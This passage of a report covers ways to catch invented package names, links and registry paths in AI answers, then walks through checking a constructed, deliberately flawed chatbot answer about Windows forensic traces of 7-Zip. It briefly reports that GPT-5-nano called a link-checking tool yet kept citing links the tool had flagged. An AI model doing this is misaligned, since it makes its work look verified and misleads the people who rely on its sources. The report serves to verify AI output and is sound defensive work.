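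Djire and colleagues also point out that a model can lower its error rate by recommending fewer packages, or none, so they score how many of its suggestions are both real and relevant to the task. On average, the model scored best when it always chose its most probable next piece of text.

### Repeated sampling and measures of uncertainty

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and distrust anything that changes. According to Rao and colleagues, SelfCheckGPT does this for ordinary prose. It scored above 93% at finding false sentences in biographies written by GPT-3, on a measure that combines precision and recall. Scores on that measure rise with the share of false sentences in the test, so the result doesn't show how well the method would work where errors are rare.

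For package names, the rerun experiment by Spracklen and colleagues suggests roughly the largest share of invented names that repeating a question could catch. Since 43% of the invented names came back in all ten reruns, a check that flagged any name missing from at least one rerun would catch the other 57%, and one that flagged only names that never came back would catch 39%.

The experiment didn't measure how often real names fail to reappear in repeated answers. That could happen often, because many tasks have several suitable packages. A model could correctly recommend `requests` in one answer and `httpx` in the next, but a consistency check would treat the change as a sign of error.

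#### Why a wrong name can recur

Repeated sampling measures how likely a model is to write a given package name. If the model writes the name with probability *q* each time, the chance of seeing it in all of *k* independent answers is *q*ᵏ. An invented name with a 95% probability appears in ten out of ten answers about 60% of the time. More samples give a better estimate of *q*, but they don't show whether the package is on PyPI.

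A low temperature makes repetition even less reliable as a check. If a model gives two names probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the first name's probability to about 98%. That name then appears almost every time, though it is no more likely to be correct. Anyone who uses repetition as a check should therefore leave the temperature at its usual setting.

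Some measures of uncertainty use the model's probabilities directly instead of repeating the question, and flag a name if the model gave it a low probability. They have the same weakness, because a model can give a high probability to an invented name that follows a common pattern and a low one to a real but obscure name. One method that Djire and colleagues tested, called Nudging, uses a second model whenever the first one's confidence falls below a threshold. It was among the methods that did worse than self-correction and retrieval when requests contained false names.

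Signals inside the model may detect errors better than the final probabilities do, but the trivia experiments by Cheang and colleagues suggest that they are similarly limited when the model makes a strong but false association.

A more promising way to use repetition is to ask the model several times for details about an item. Rao and colleagues describe an experiment by Agrawal and colleagues in which models recalled real papers' authors accurately but gave inconsistent authors for invented papers. A model might similarly name a different maintainer each time it is asked about a package that doesn't exist. Nobody seems to have tested this on package names or file paths. A model would probably also give inconsistent details about real but obscure software.

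#### Asking a different model

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two models each accept 20% of the invented names they check. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 4% of the names. If both accept the same names, the figure stays at 20%.

The evidence for checking one model's answer against another's is mixed. In the 2024 package experiment, only one model produced each of 81% of the distinct invented names, which suggests that a second model would often disagree. But in 2026, 42% of the mentions of invented names were of names that all five newer models invented. For those names, agreement between models would wrongly suggest that the package exists.

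Models from the same family are a particularly poor check on each other. *Names Can Hurt* took 85 requests that Llama-3.1-8B couldn't answer without a flagged name and gave them to the larger Llama-3.3-70B, which also failed on 71 (84%), often with the same invented names. The high failure rate is partly due to the requests, since some asked for nonexistent packages and the smaller model had already failed on all of them. The study didn't test a model from another company, so it doesn't show how much that would have helped.

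### Letting models check their own links

A check can also combine lookups with models. Rao and colleagues wrote a small program called urlhealth, which requests a web page and sorts the link into one of four classes. A link is live if the page loads. A link that returns code 404 is stale if the Wayback Machine has a copy of the page and probably fabricated if it doesn't. Any other result, such as a blocked visit or a failed connection, leaves the link unclassified.

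The researchers gave this tool to three models with web search and asked them 435 questions from specialists. The models could check their links and replace the bad ones before finishing the answer:

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-resolving links without the tool | 4.9% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| Non-resolving links with the tool | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Live links with the tool | 79.3% | 88.9% | 78.0% |
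| Unclassified links with the tool | 20.2% | 10.3% | 19.7% |

The improvement is large for all three models. However, the paper reports that 2.4% of all the links GPT-5.1 proposed returned a 404 error, four times the figure for its final answers. Presumably the model dropped or replaced most of the dead links before it finished, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The unclassified links matter more, because some of them are dead too. Rao's team opened 600 unclassified links from an earlier set of answers in a real browser, and 11% were dead. If the same was true here, the unclassified links would add 1.4 to 2.2 percentage points to each model's share of dead links. The totals would then be about 1.5 to 3%, which is still far below the original rates for Gemini and GPT-5.1 but only a drop of about half for Claude. The original rates also leave out unclassified links, so Claude's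 real improvement was probably somewhat larger.

The trial also didn't test whether the new links supported the answers. When a check flags a link as dead, a model can replace it with any working page on the same subject and leave the claim unchanged. The answer then looks better sourced, although the claim may still be wrong.

Some models don't act on the results. In an early version of the trial, the small model GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links the tool had already flagged. Of the links in its final answers, 7.5% were not live, and 48 fabricated links remained, some after as many as 14 rounds of checking. A program that automatically removed flagged links would have prevented this. A tool call in a model's log therefore isn't proof that the model used the result.

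### Comparing the methods

No comparable test covers Windows registry keys or system file locations. A lookup on a test machine with the right version of Windows would catch many wrong paths, but would also flag correct keys that Windows creates only on first use.

The rates below come from different test sets and can't be used to rank the methods:

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | What it wrongly flags |
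|---|---|---|---|
| Shell command checker in *Look Before You Leap* | 95.8% of invalid commands, all made by altering valid ones | Options of programs without readable help text; real options with the wrong meaning | 10.0% of valid commands, because of gaps in the help text |
| StateMirror, by Shan and colleagues | 72% of bad actions in failed agent runs, 53% in successful ones | Names it can't extract; errors that arise only while a program runs | 5.8% of difficult cases, but about 0.1% of actions in live use |
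| Code-reading tools tested by Miranda-Pena and colleagues | 14 to 85% of invented library features | Features that Python settles only at run time | Working code; 5 to 72% of Pyright's warnings |
| Package lookup with a table of import names | Names that PyPI doesn't list | Unrelated or harmful packages registered under the name | Import names missing from the table |
| Package metadata | Some suspicious packages that do exist; recall unknown | Harmful packages with convincing metadata | New and small packages; rate unknown |
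| A model judging package names, tested by Spracklen and colleagues | Most invented names with three of four models | Many invented names with CodeLlama | Some real names, which outnumber the correct warnings when inventions are rare |
| Repeated sampling, estimated from reruns by Spracklen and colleagues | 39 to 57% of invented package names | Names that come back every time | Real names when several packages suit the task; rate unknown |
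| A larger model from the same family, in *Names Can Hurt* | Replaced the flagged names in 14 of 85 failed requests | Names that both models invent | Not measured |
| urlhealth, by Rao and colleagues | Links that return a 404 error | Working pages that don't support the claim; missing pages that a site reports as working | Few live pages, but it leaves 10 to 20% of links unclassified |

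## A procedure for checking an answer before using it

Suppose an examiner has the disk of a Windows 10 computer and wants to know whether anyone ran 7-Zip, a file compression program, on that computer. The examiner asks a chatbot how to show this, leaving out names and other case details. The Academy of Experts' *Guidance for Expert Witnesses on the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) treats entering confidential case data into a public AI tool as prohibited.

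The following answer is constructed for illustration:

> The prefetch files in `C:\Windows\Prefetch` are the place to start. Eric Zimmerman's PECmd, available from `tools.example.com/pecmd`, shows how often and when each program ran. You can read the same files in Python after running `pip install libscca-python`. Windows also keeps a list of every program each account has run, under `HKLM\SYSTEM\CurrentControlSet\Services\bam\UserSettings`. You can search it for all accounts with `reg query HKLM\SYSTEM\CurrentControlSet\Services\bam\UserSettings /s /f 7zFM.exe /e`.

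`7zFM.exe` is the program file for 7-Zip's main window. The tool, the package and the folder are real, but the download address is not. Nobody can register that address, because `example.com` is reserved for use in documentation. The answer contains other mistakes, but a stranger could not exploit those either.

The examiner checks whether each item exists, whether it is the intended one, and whether it works as described. A lookup can usually show whether it exists. Confirming that it is the intended item requires tracing it to its author or to the right version of Windows. Confirming that it works as described requires reading its documentation and testing it on data with a known answer.

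Asking the questions in that order is safest. Installing or running something to find out whether it exists is unsafe, because a stranger may have registered the name and the code could do harm before the examiner learns anything about it.

### The tool and its link

The examiner should look for Zimmerman's own project page without using the link in the answer, for example through training material or the documentation of a tool already in use. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Concise Guide for Evaluating Open Source Software* (2025) recommends following the link from the project's website and checking whether a GitHub project is a copy ("fork") of another. It also recommends checking the project's age and popularity, and whether a similar name is more popular.

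If the author's page lists the tool, the tool exists and the page shows where to get it. If the page doesn't list it, the tool may be invented, withdrawn or someone else's work. A copy under another person's account may contain changes the author never saw.

PECmd is on Zimmerman's GitHub page, so it passes. The download address belongs to a different site that Zimmerman doesn't link to, so the examiner shouldn't download anything from it, even if the page loads and looks professional.

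For a link that the examiner only wants to read or cite, the next step is to request the page. The command `curl.exe -I` followed by the address asks the server for its status without fetching the page itself. Some servers reject this kind of request, so Rao and colleagues follow up with an ordinary one when they get code 403, 405 or 501. If the page is missing, the examiner looks up the same address in the Wayback Machine:

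| Server's reply | Archive | What the result proves |
|---|---|---|
| Page loads | Not needed yet | Something is at the address, which may be a "not found" message or the wrong page |
| Code 404 | Has a copy | Something was once there, and the copy shows whether it supported the claim |
| Code 404 | Has no copy | The address is probably invented, but the archive may have missed a real page |
| Code 403 or 429, or no reply | Either | Nothing yet about whether the page is there now; try a browser |

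An archived page can still be good evidence of what a manual said on a certain date, but it is a poor source of software because an old copy may lack security fixes and the examiner must also establish who published it.

### The Python package

The examiner can open the page for `libscca-python` on PyPI in a browser, or have a script read the record at `pypi.org/pypi/libscca-python/json`. Neither step downloads the package. If there is no record, PyPI currently has no package under that name, but the name may be an import name or the package may have been removed. The examiner should therefore check the project's documentation before calling the name invented.

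If there is a record, someone has registered the name. The package's creation date, publisher and source code help to show whether it is the one described in the answer.

Python's *PEP 700* defines a machine-readable record of every published version of a package and the upload time of each file. The earliest upload time approximates the package's creation date, although the publisher may have deleted older files. If the package first appeared after the chatbot wrote its answer, the answer can't have been referring to it. An examiner who finds this when checking an old set of notes should stop the check and treat the package as a possible attack.

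Identifying the publisher takes more care, because the uploader supplies much of the text on a PyPI page. According to PyPI's *Project Metadata*, the "Maintainers" section lists the accounts with a role in the project, but the names under "Credits" come from the package itself. PyPI marks some links as verified, which means only that the package owner controlled the address at the time of upload. PyPI doesn't repeat the check, and it warns that the label doesn't indicate whether the address is safe now.

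An attacker can fake these details, but would find it much harder to make the real project link to a fake package. The examiner should open the project page for libscca, the library that this package makes available in Python, and look for the package's PyPI name in the instructions. If the name isn't there, the examiner can compare the source code or ask the maintainer.

The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, advises being suspicious of packages that are less than 30 days old, have very few downloads or have a single maintainer with no other packages. Many legitimate forensic packages have one author and few users, so the examiner should read the source code when a package has few downloads. Waiting is more justified when the package was created only last week.

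Even downloading a package with `pip` can be unsafe. Some packages distributed as source code have to be built before a program can read their metadata, according to pypackaging-native, a guide to Python packaging problems. Building can run code from the package, so `pip download` is not a safe substitute for looking the package up.

### The folder and the Windows registry key

The examiner can check both locations on a reference machine, which is a clean computer or virtual machine with the same version of Windows as the case computer. "Windows 10" is not specific enough, so the examiner needs the exact build number, which is in the seized disk's `SOFTWARE` file under `Microsoft\Windows NT\CurrentVersion`. In this example it is 19045, which is version 22H2.

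Some traces appear only after a program is first used, so the examiner should install 7-Zip from its official site, run it and then look for the trace. Running `dir C:\Windows\Prefetch\7ZFM*` from an administrator's command prompt should list a file whose name begins with `7ZFM.EXE`. If the file wasn't there before 7-Zip was run, the folder is right and running 7-Zip leaves a trace in it. If no file appears, the folder may be wrong or the machine may have prefetching turned off. An "access denied" message means only that the examiner needs more rights.

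The examiner can check the Windows registry key with `reg query HKLM\SYSTEM\CurrentControlSet\Services\bam\UserSettings`. According to Microsoft's *reg query*, the command returns 0 for success and 1 for failure. A typing error or a lack of permission also counts as failure, so a script that treats every 1 as "key doesn't exist" will make mistakes. The examiner should also read the error message.

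On version 22H2, this query should fail to find the key. The Background Activity Moderator (BAM) is a Windows component that limits background programs to save power. Windows kept BAM's list at the path in the answer until version 1809, which moved it to `bam\State\UserSettings`. The path is stale, but it would have been correct on version 1803.

The examiner can find the new location by searching for the last part of the path:

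`reg query HKLM\SYSTEM\CurrentControlSet\Services /s /k /f UserSettings`

Here `/s` includes all subkeys, `/f` gives the text to find, and `/k` limits the search to key names. *Investigating Windows Registry* (Afonin, 2026) gives the same new location and explains that the list has a subkey for each account, named after the account's security identifier. If the reference machine has an entry for 7-Zip there after the test run, the corrected path is right for this version.

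On the seized disk, the `Select` key in the `SYSTEM` file shows which numbered set to use in place of `CurrentControlSet`.

#### When a correct location is empty

A similar key called `dam`, next to `bam`, records activity on devices with Modern Standby, a low-power sleep mode. Afonin notes that it is usually empty on desktop computers. A reference machine without Modern Standby would therefore show nothing under `dam`, even though the path is correct. If the case computer is a laptop, the reference machine should be one too.

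Checking at the wrong time can also give a misleading result. Windows holds ShimCache, another record of program files, in memory and writes it to the Windows registry only when the computer shuts down or restarts, so the examiner has to restart the reference machine before looking for a new entry. Windows may also remove older BAM entries when it starts, so it is best to check BAM first, restart, and then check ShimCache.

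Some locations are specific to one user account. UserAssist, which records programs a user opened from the desktop or Start menu, is in each user's `NTUSER.DAT` file. On a running machine, a query that begins with `HKCU` reads the settings of whoever runs the command, so an examiner logged in as an administrator could query the right key and find no trace of the suspect's activity.

On 64-bit Windows, 32-bit and 64-bit programs may see different copies of some keys under `HKLM\SOFTWARE`. The `/reg:32` and `/reg:64` options choose between them, and the examiner should try both before recording that such a key is missing.

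### The command and its option

The program `reg` comes with Windows, so the examiner can safely display its help text on the reference machine with `reg query /?`. The command `where reg` shows which file will run, in case another program of the same name comes first in the search path. If a program isn't installed yet, the examiner has to use the author's documentation for the right version instead.

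An option missing from the help text may be invented, undocumented or from another version. Even when an option is listed, the examiner still has to read its description. All the options in the constructed answer exist. `/s` searches the subkeys and `/f` gives the text to find, but `/e` limits the results to exact matches rather than widening the search.

BAM identifies ordinary programs by their full path, such as `\Device\HarddiskVolume3\Program Files\7-Zip\7zFM.exe`, which is not an exact match for `7zFM.exe`. So even with the corrected key, the command will run normally and find nothing.

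This is the most dangerous mistake in the answer, because an examiner who has just fixed the path may trust the result. The search finds no matches on the reference machine, where the examiner knows 7-Zip has run, so the search must be at fault. The same command without `/e` finds the entry.

### What the traces and tools can show

The answer also claims that BAM lists every program each account has run, but Afonin reports that many systems keep entries for only about a week and that BAM may miss programs run from USB drives or network shares. If the suspected use was three months ago, a missing entry is almost no evidence that the program was not run.

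Other traces can suggest that a program ran when it didn't. ShimCache may include a file that someone only saw in a folder window. The run count in UserAssist can increase when a user opens a program's file location from the Windows search menu, even if the user doesn't start the program. To show that 7-Zip ran, the examiner should check that traces Windows creates in different ways, such as a prefetch file and a BAM entry, agree.

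The examiner should also test the tools, on an isolated machine and only after establishing who published them. The examiner can run 7-Zip five times on the reference machine, write down the time of each run, and compare those times with PECmd's output. Reading the same prefetch files with a second program, such as one based on `libscca-python`, can reveal a fault in PECmd if the two programs don't share code.

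If the chatbot also writes a script, ready-made test data may be available for checking it. The AutoDFBench framework by Wickramasekara and colleagues has 63 test cases and 10,968 scenarios with known answers, which can be used to score both forensic tools and generated code. They cover text searches, deleted files, file carving (recovering files without their names or locations), the Windows registry and SQLite databases. They don't cover Prefetch files, so the examiner needs to build a test for any script that reads those.

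### Checks that are not independent

If the examiner asks the same chatbot "Are you sure?", a confident reply is not evidence of what is on the disk. A second model can help, but Cyber Triage points out that this check is better at catching faulty reasoning than missing knowledge. A second model that learned the old BAM path from the same articles as the first will probably fail to flag it.

A web search can fail in the same way, because models wrote some of the pages it finds. LLMpedia's *SWGDE* says that the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence, an American body that publishes forensic guidance, was dissolved in 2014. According to a notice at the top, GPT-5-mini wrote the entry from memory. But the group's own site, SWGDE, announced a meeting in Oregon for August and September 2026. Anyone who checked a chatbot's claim about the group against the LLMpedia entry would be comparing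 one model's memory with another's.

A useful source has direct evidence of the thing being checked. PyPI has a record of the names it has issued, the reference machine shows where that version of Windows stores its data, and Zimmerman knows which tools he has published. An article that explains how its author tested a path is better evidence than ten that list the path without testing it.

### What to check first

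The examiner should first check the package, the download link and any command that deletes, changes or sends data, and should finish these checks before copying anything from the answer. A mistake in the package or link could let a stranger's code run on a machine that holds evidence.

The next items to check are those whose failure could be mistaken for a finding. In this example, a wrong BAM key or `/e` option could produce a false "nothing found". The claim that BAM lists every program belongs here too, because it affects what an empty result means. The prefetch folder is less urgent, since an examiner who expects hundreds of files there would notice a wrong folder. A dead link to background reading can wait until someone wants to cite it.

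How much checking an answer needs depends on how it will be used. Cyber Triage suggests that a low-severity security alert may need little human checking, but that a person should verify every item in the final result of a criminal case that could send someone to prison. It also advises concentrating on the artefacts that matter to the investigation's account of events. This saves time when a model has commented on thousands of files, but the examiner also needs a list of the searches behind each negative conclusion.

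The Academy of Experts distinguishes low-risk uses of AI, such as research, from high-risk ones, such as analysis on which the expert's opinion will rest. It says research can also become high-risk if the expert is unfamiliar with the subject. Asking a chatbot where Windows keeps a trace would normally count as research, but if the examiner then uses that location to conclude that nobody ran 7-Zip, it is safer to treat the use as high-risk. The guidance calls for experts to tell the instructing lawyers before any high-risk use and make sure they don't object.

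### What to automate

Lookups are the best steps to automate. A script can extract package names and links from an answer, fetch the package records, request the pages and query a list of keys on the reference machine. It can also compare options with a program's help text. Each lookup should have three possible results: "found", "not found" and "could not tell". Treating "could not tell" as "not found" would turn blocked pages and refused permissions into false alarms, and ignoring those cases would let bad links through.

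Rao's link checker, urlhealth, is 83 lines of Python and sorts links in a similar way. Because it is a package, users should check its PyPI record before installing it.

For packages, OWASP recommends a list of approved names and an automatic block on anything below a minimum age. For the age block, the Python installer uv has an `exclude-newer` setting, which ignores files uploaded after a given date. The setting needs the upload dates that PEP 700 added. GitLab's feature request *Python Package Registry should support the modern JSON format* reports that GitLab's package registry did not supply them. An organisation that gets its packages through an internal copy should therefore test the block with a package it knows to be new.

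Instructions to the model are a weaker safeguard. A guide from OpenSSF (2025) includes a sample prompt with an instruction for code assistants not to add dependencies that may be malicious or hallucinated. This instruction is easy to add, but a model can't follow it reliably if it can't look up dependency names.

Even when an item exists, a person still has to decide whether it is the right one and whether it supports the conclusion. A script could have confirmed that `/e` exists without detecting that it ruins the search.

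### What to record

Guidance for expert witnesses is currently more specific on this than forensic standards are. In summer 2026, SWGDE's list of final documents included guidance on tool testing and report writing, but no title on generative AI. ASTM, a standards organisation, says it is drafting a document on how forensic laboratories should govern their use of AI because no minimum requirements exist.

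The Academy of Experts asks experts to keep a written record, as they work, of how they used the AI tool and its output, any problems they had and the safeguards they used. The record should be detailed enough for a court to understand why the expert took each step, and for high-risk uses it should include the prompts. Experts should be ready to disclose the record and should check whether the court's rules require them to disclose that they used AI.

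The examiner should save the whole conversation at the time, with the model's version if the service shows it, because the conversation can be hard to recover later. Forensic Focus' *Managing GenAI Risk In Police Investigations* warns that investigators who don't preserve prompts and drafts may be unable to submit the resulting material, and that many AI tools can be used without logging in. Forensic Focus' *AI In Digital Forensics* advises documenting the verification step every time.

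For the BAM key, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin | Chatbot and model version, date, file name of the saved conversation |
| Item as given | `HKLM\SYSTEM\CurrentControlSet\Services\bam\UserSettings` |
| Check | `reg query` on a clean Windows 10 machine, build 19045, after running 7-Zip |
| Result | Key not found; entry for 7-Zip present under `bam\State\UserSettings` |
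| Second source | Afonin, same location |
| Change to the command | New key; `/e` removed because it allows only exact matches |
| Known limits | About a week of entries; may miss USB drives and network shares |

Failed checks belong in the record as well, both to show that the examiner tested the answer and to keep a colleague from copying the old path out of the saved conversation. Cyber Triage's software similarly starts any text that a model adds to a case with "[AI]" so that reviewers know what to verify. The French and German security agencies, quoted by OpenSSF, suggest flagging AI-written blocks of code and documenting the tools used.

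The professional report should cite the evidence that confirmed the path, which here is the test on the reference machine. If the search of the case disk finds nothing, the wording should stay close to what the examiner did:

> I searched the Background Activity Moderator entries for all accounts and found none for 7-Zip. On a test machine with the same build of Windows, running 7-Zip created an entry there. Windows often keeps these entries for only about a week, so this result does not show whether anyone ran 7-Zip earlier.
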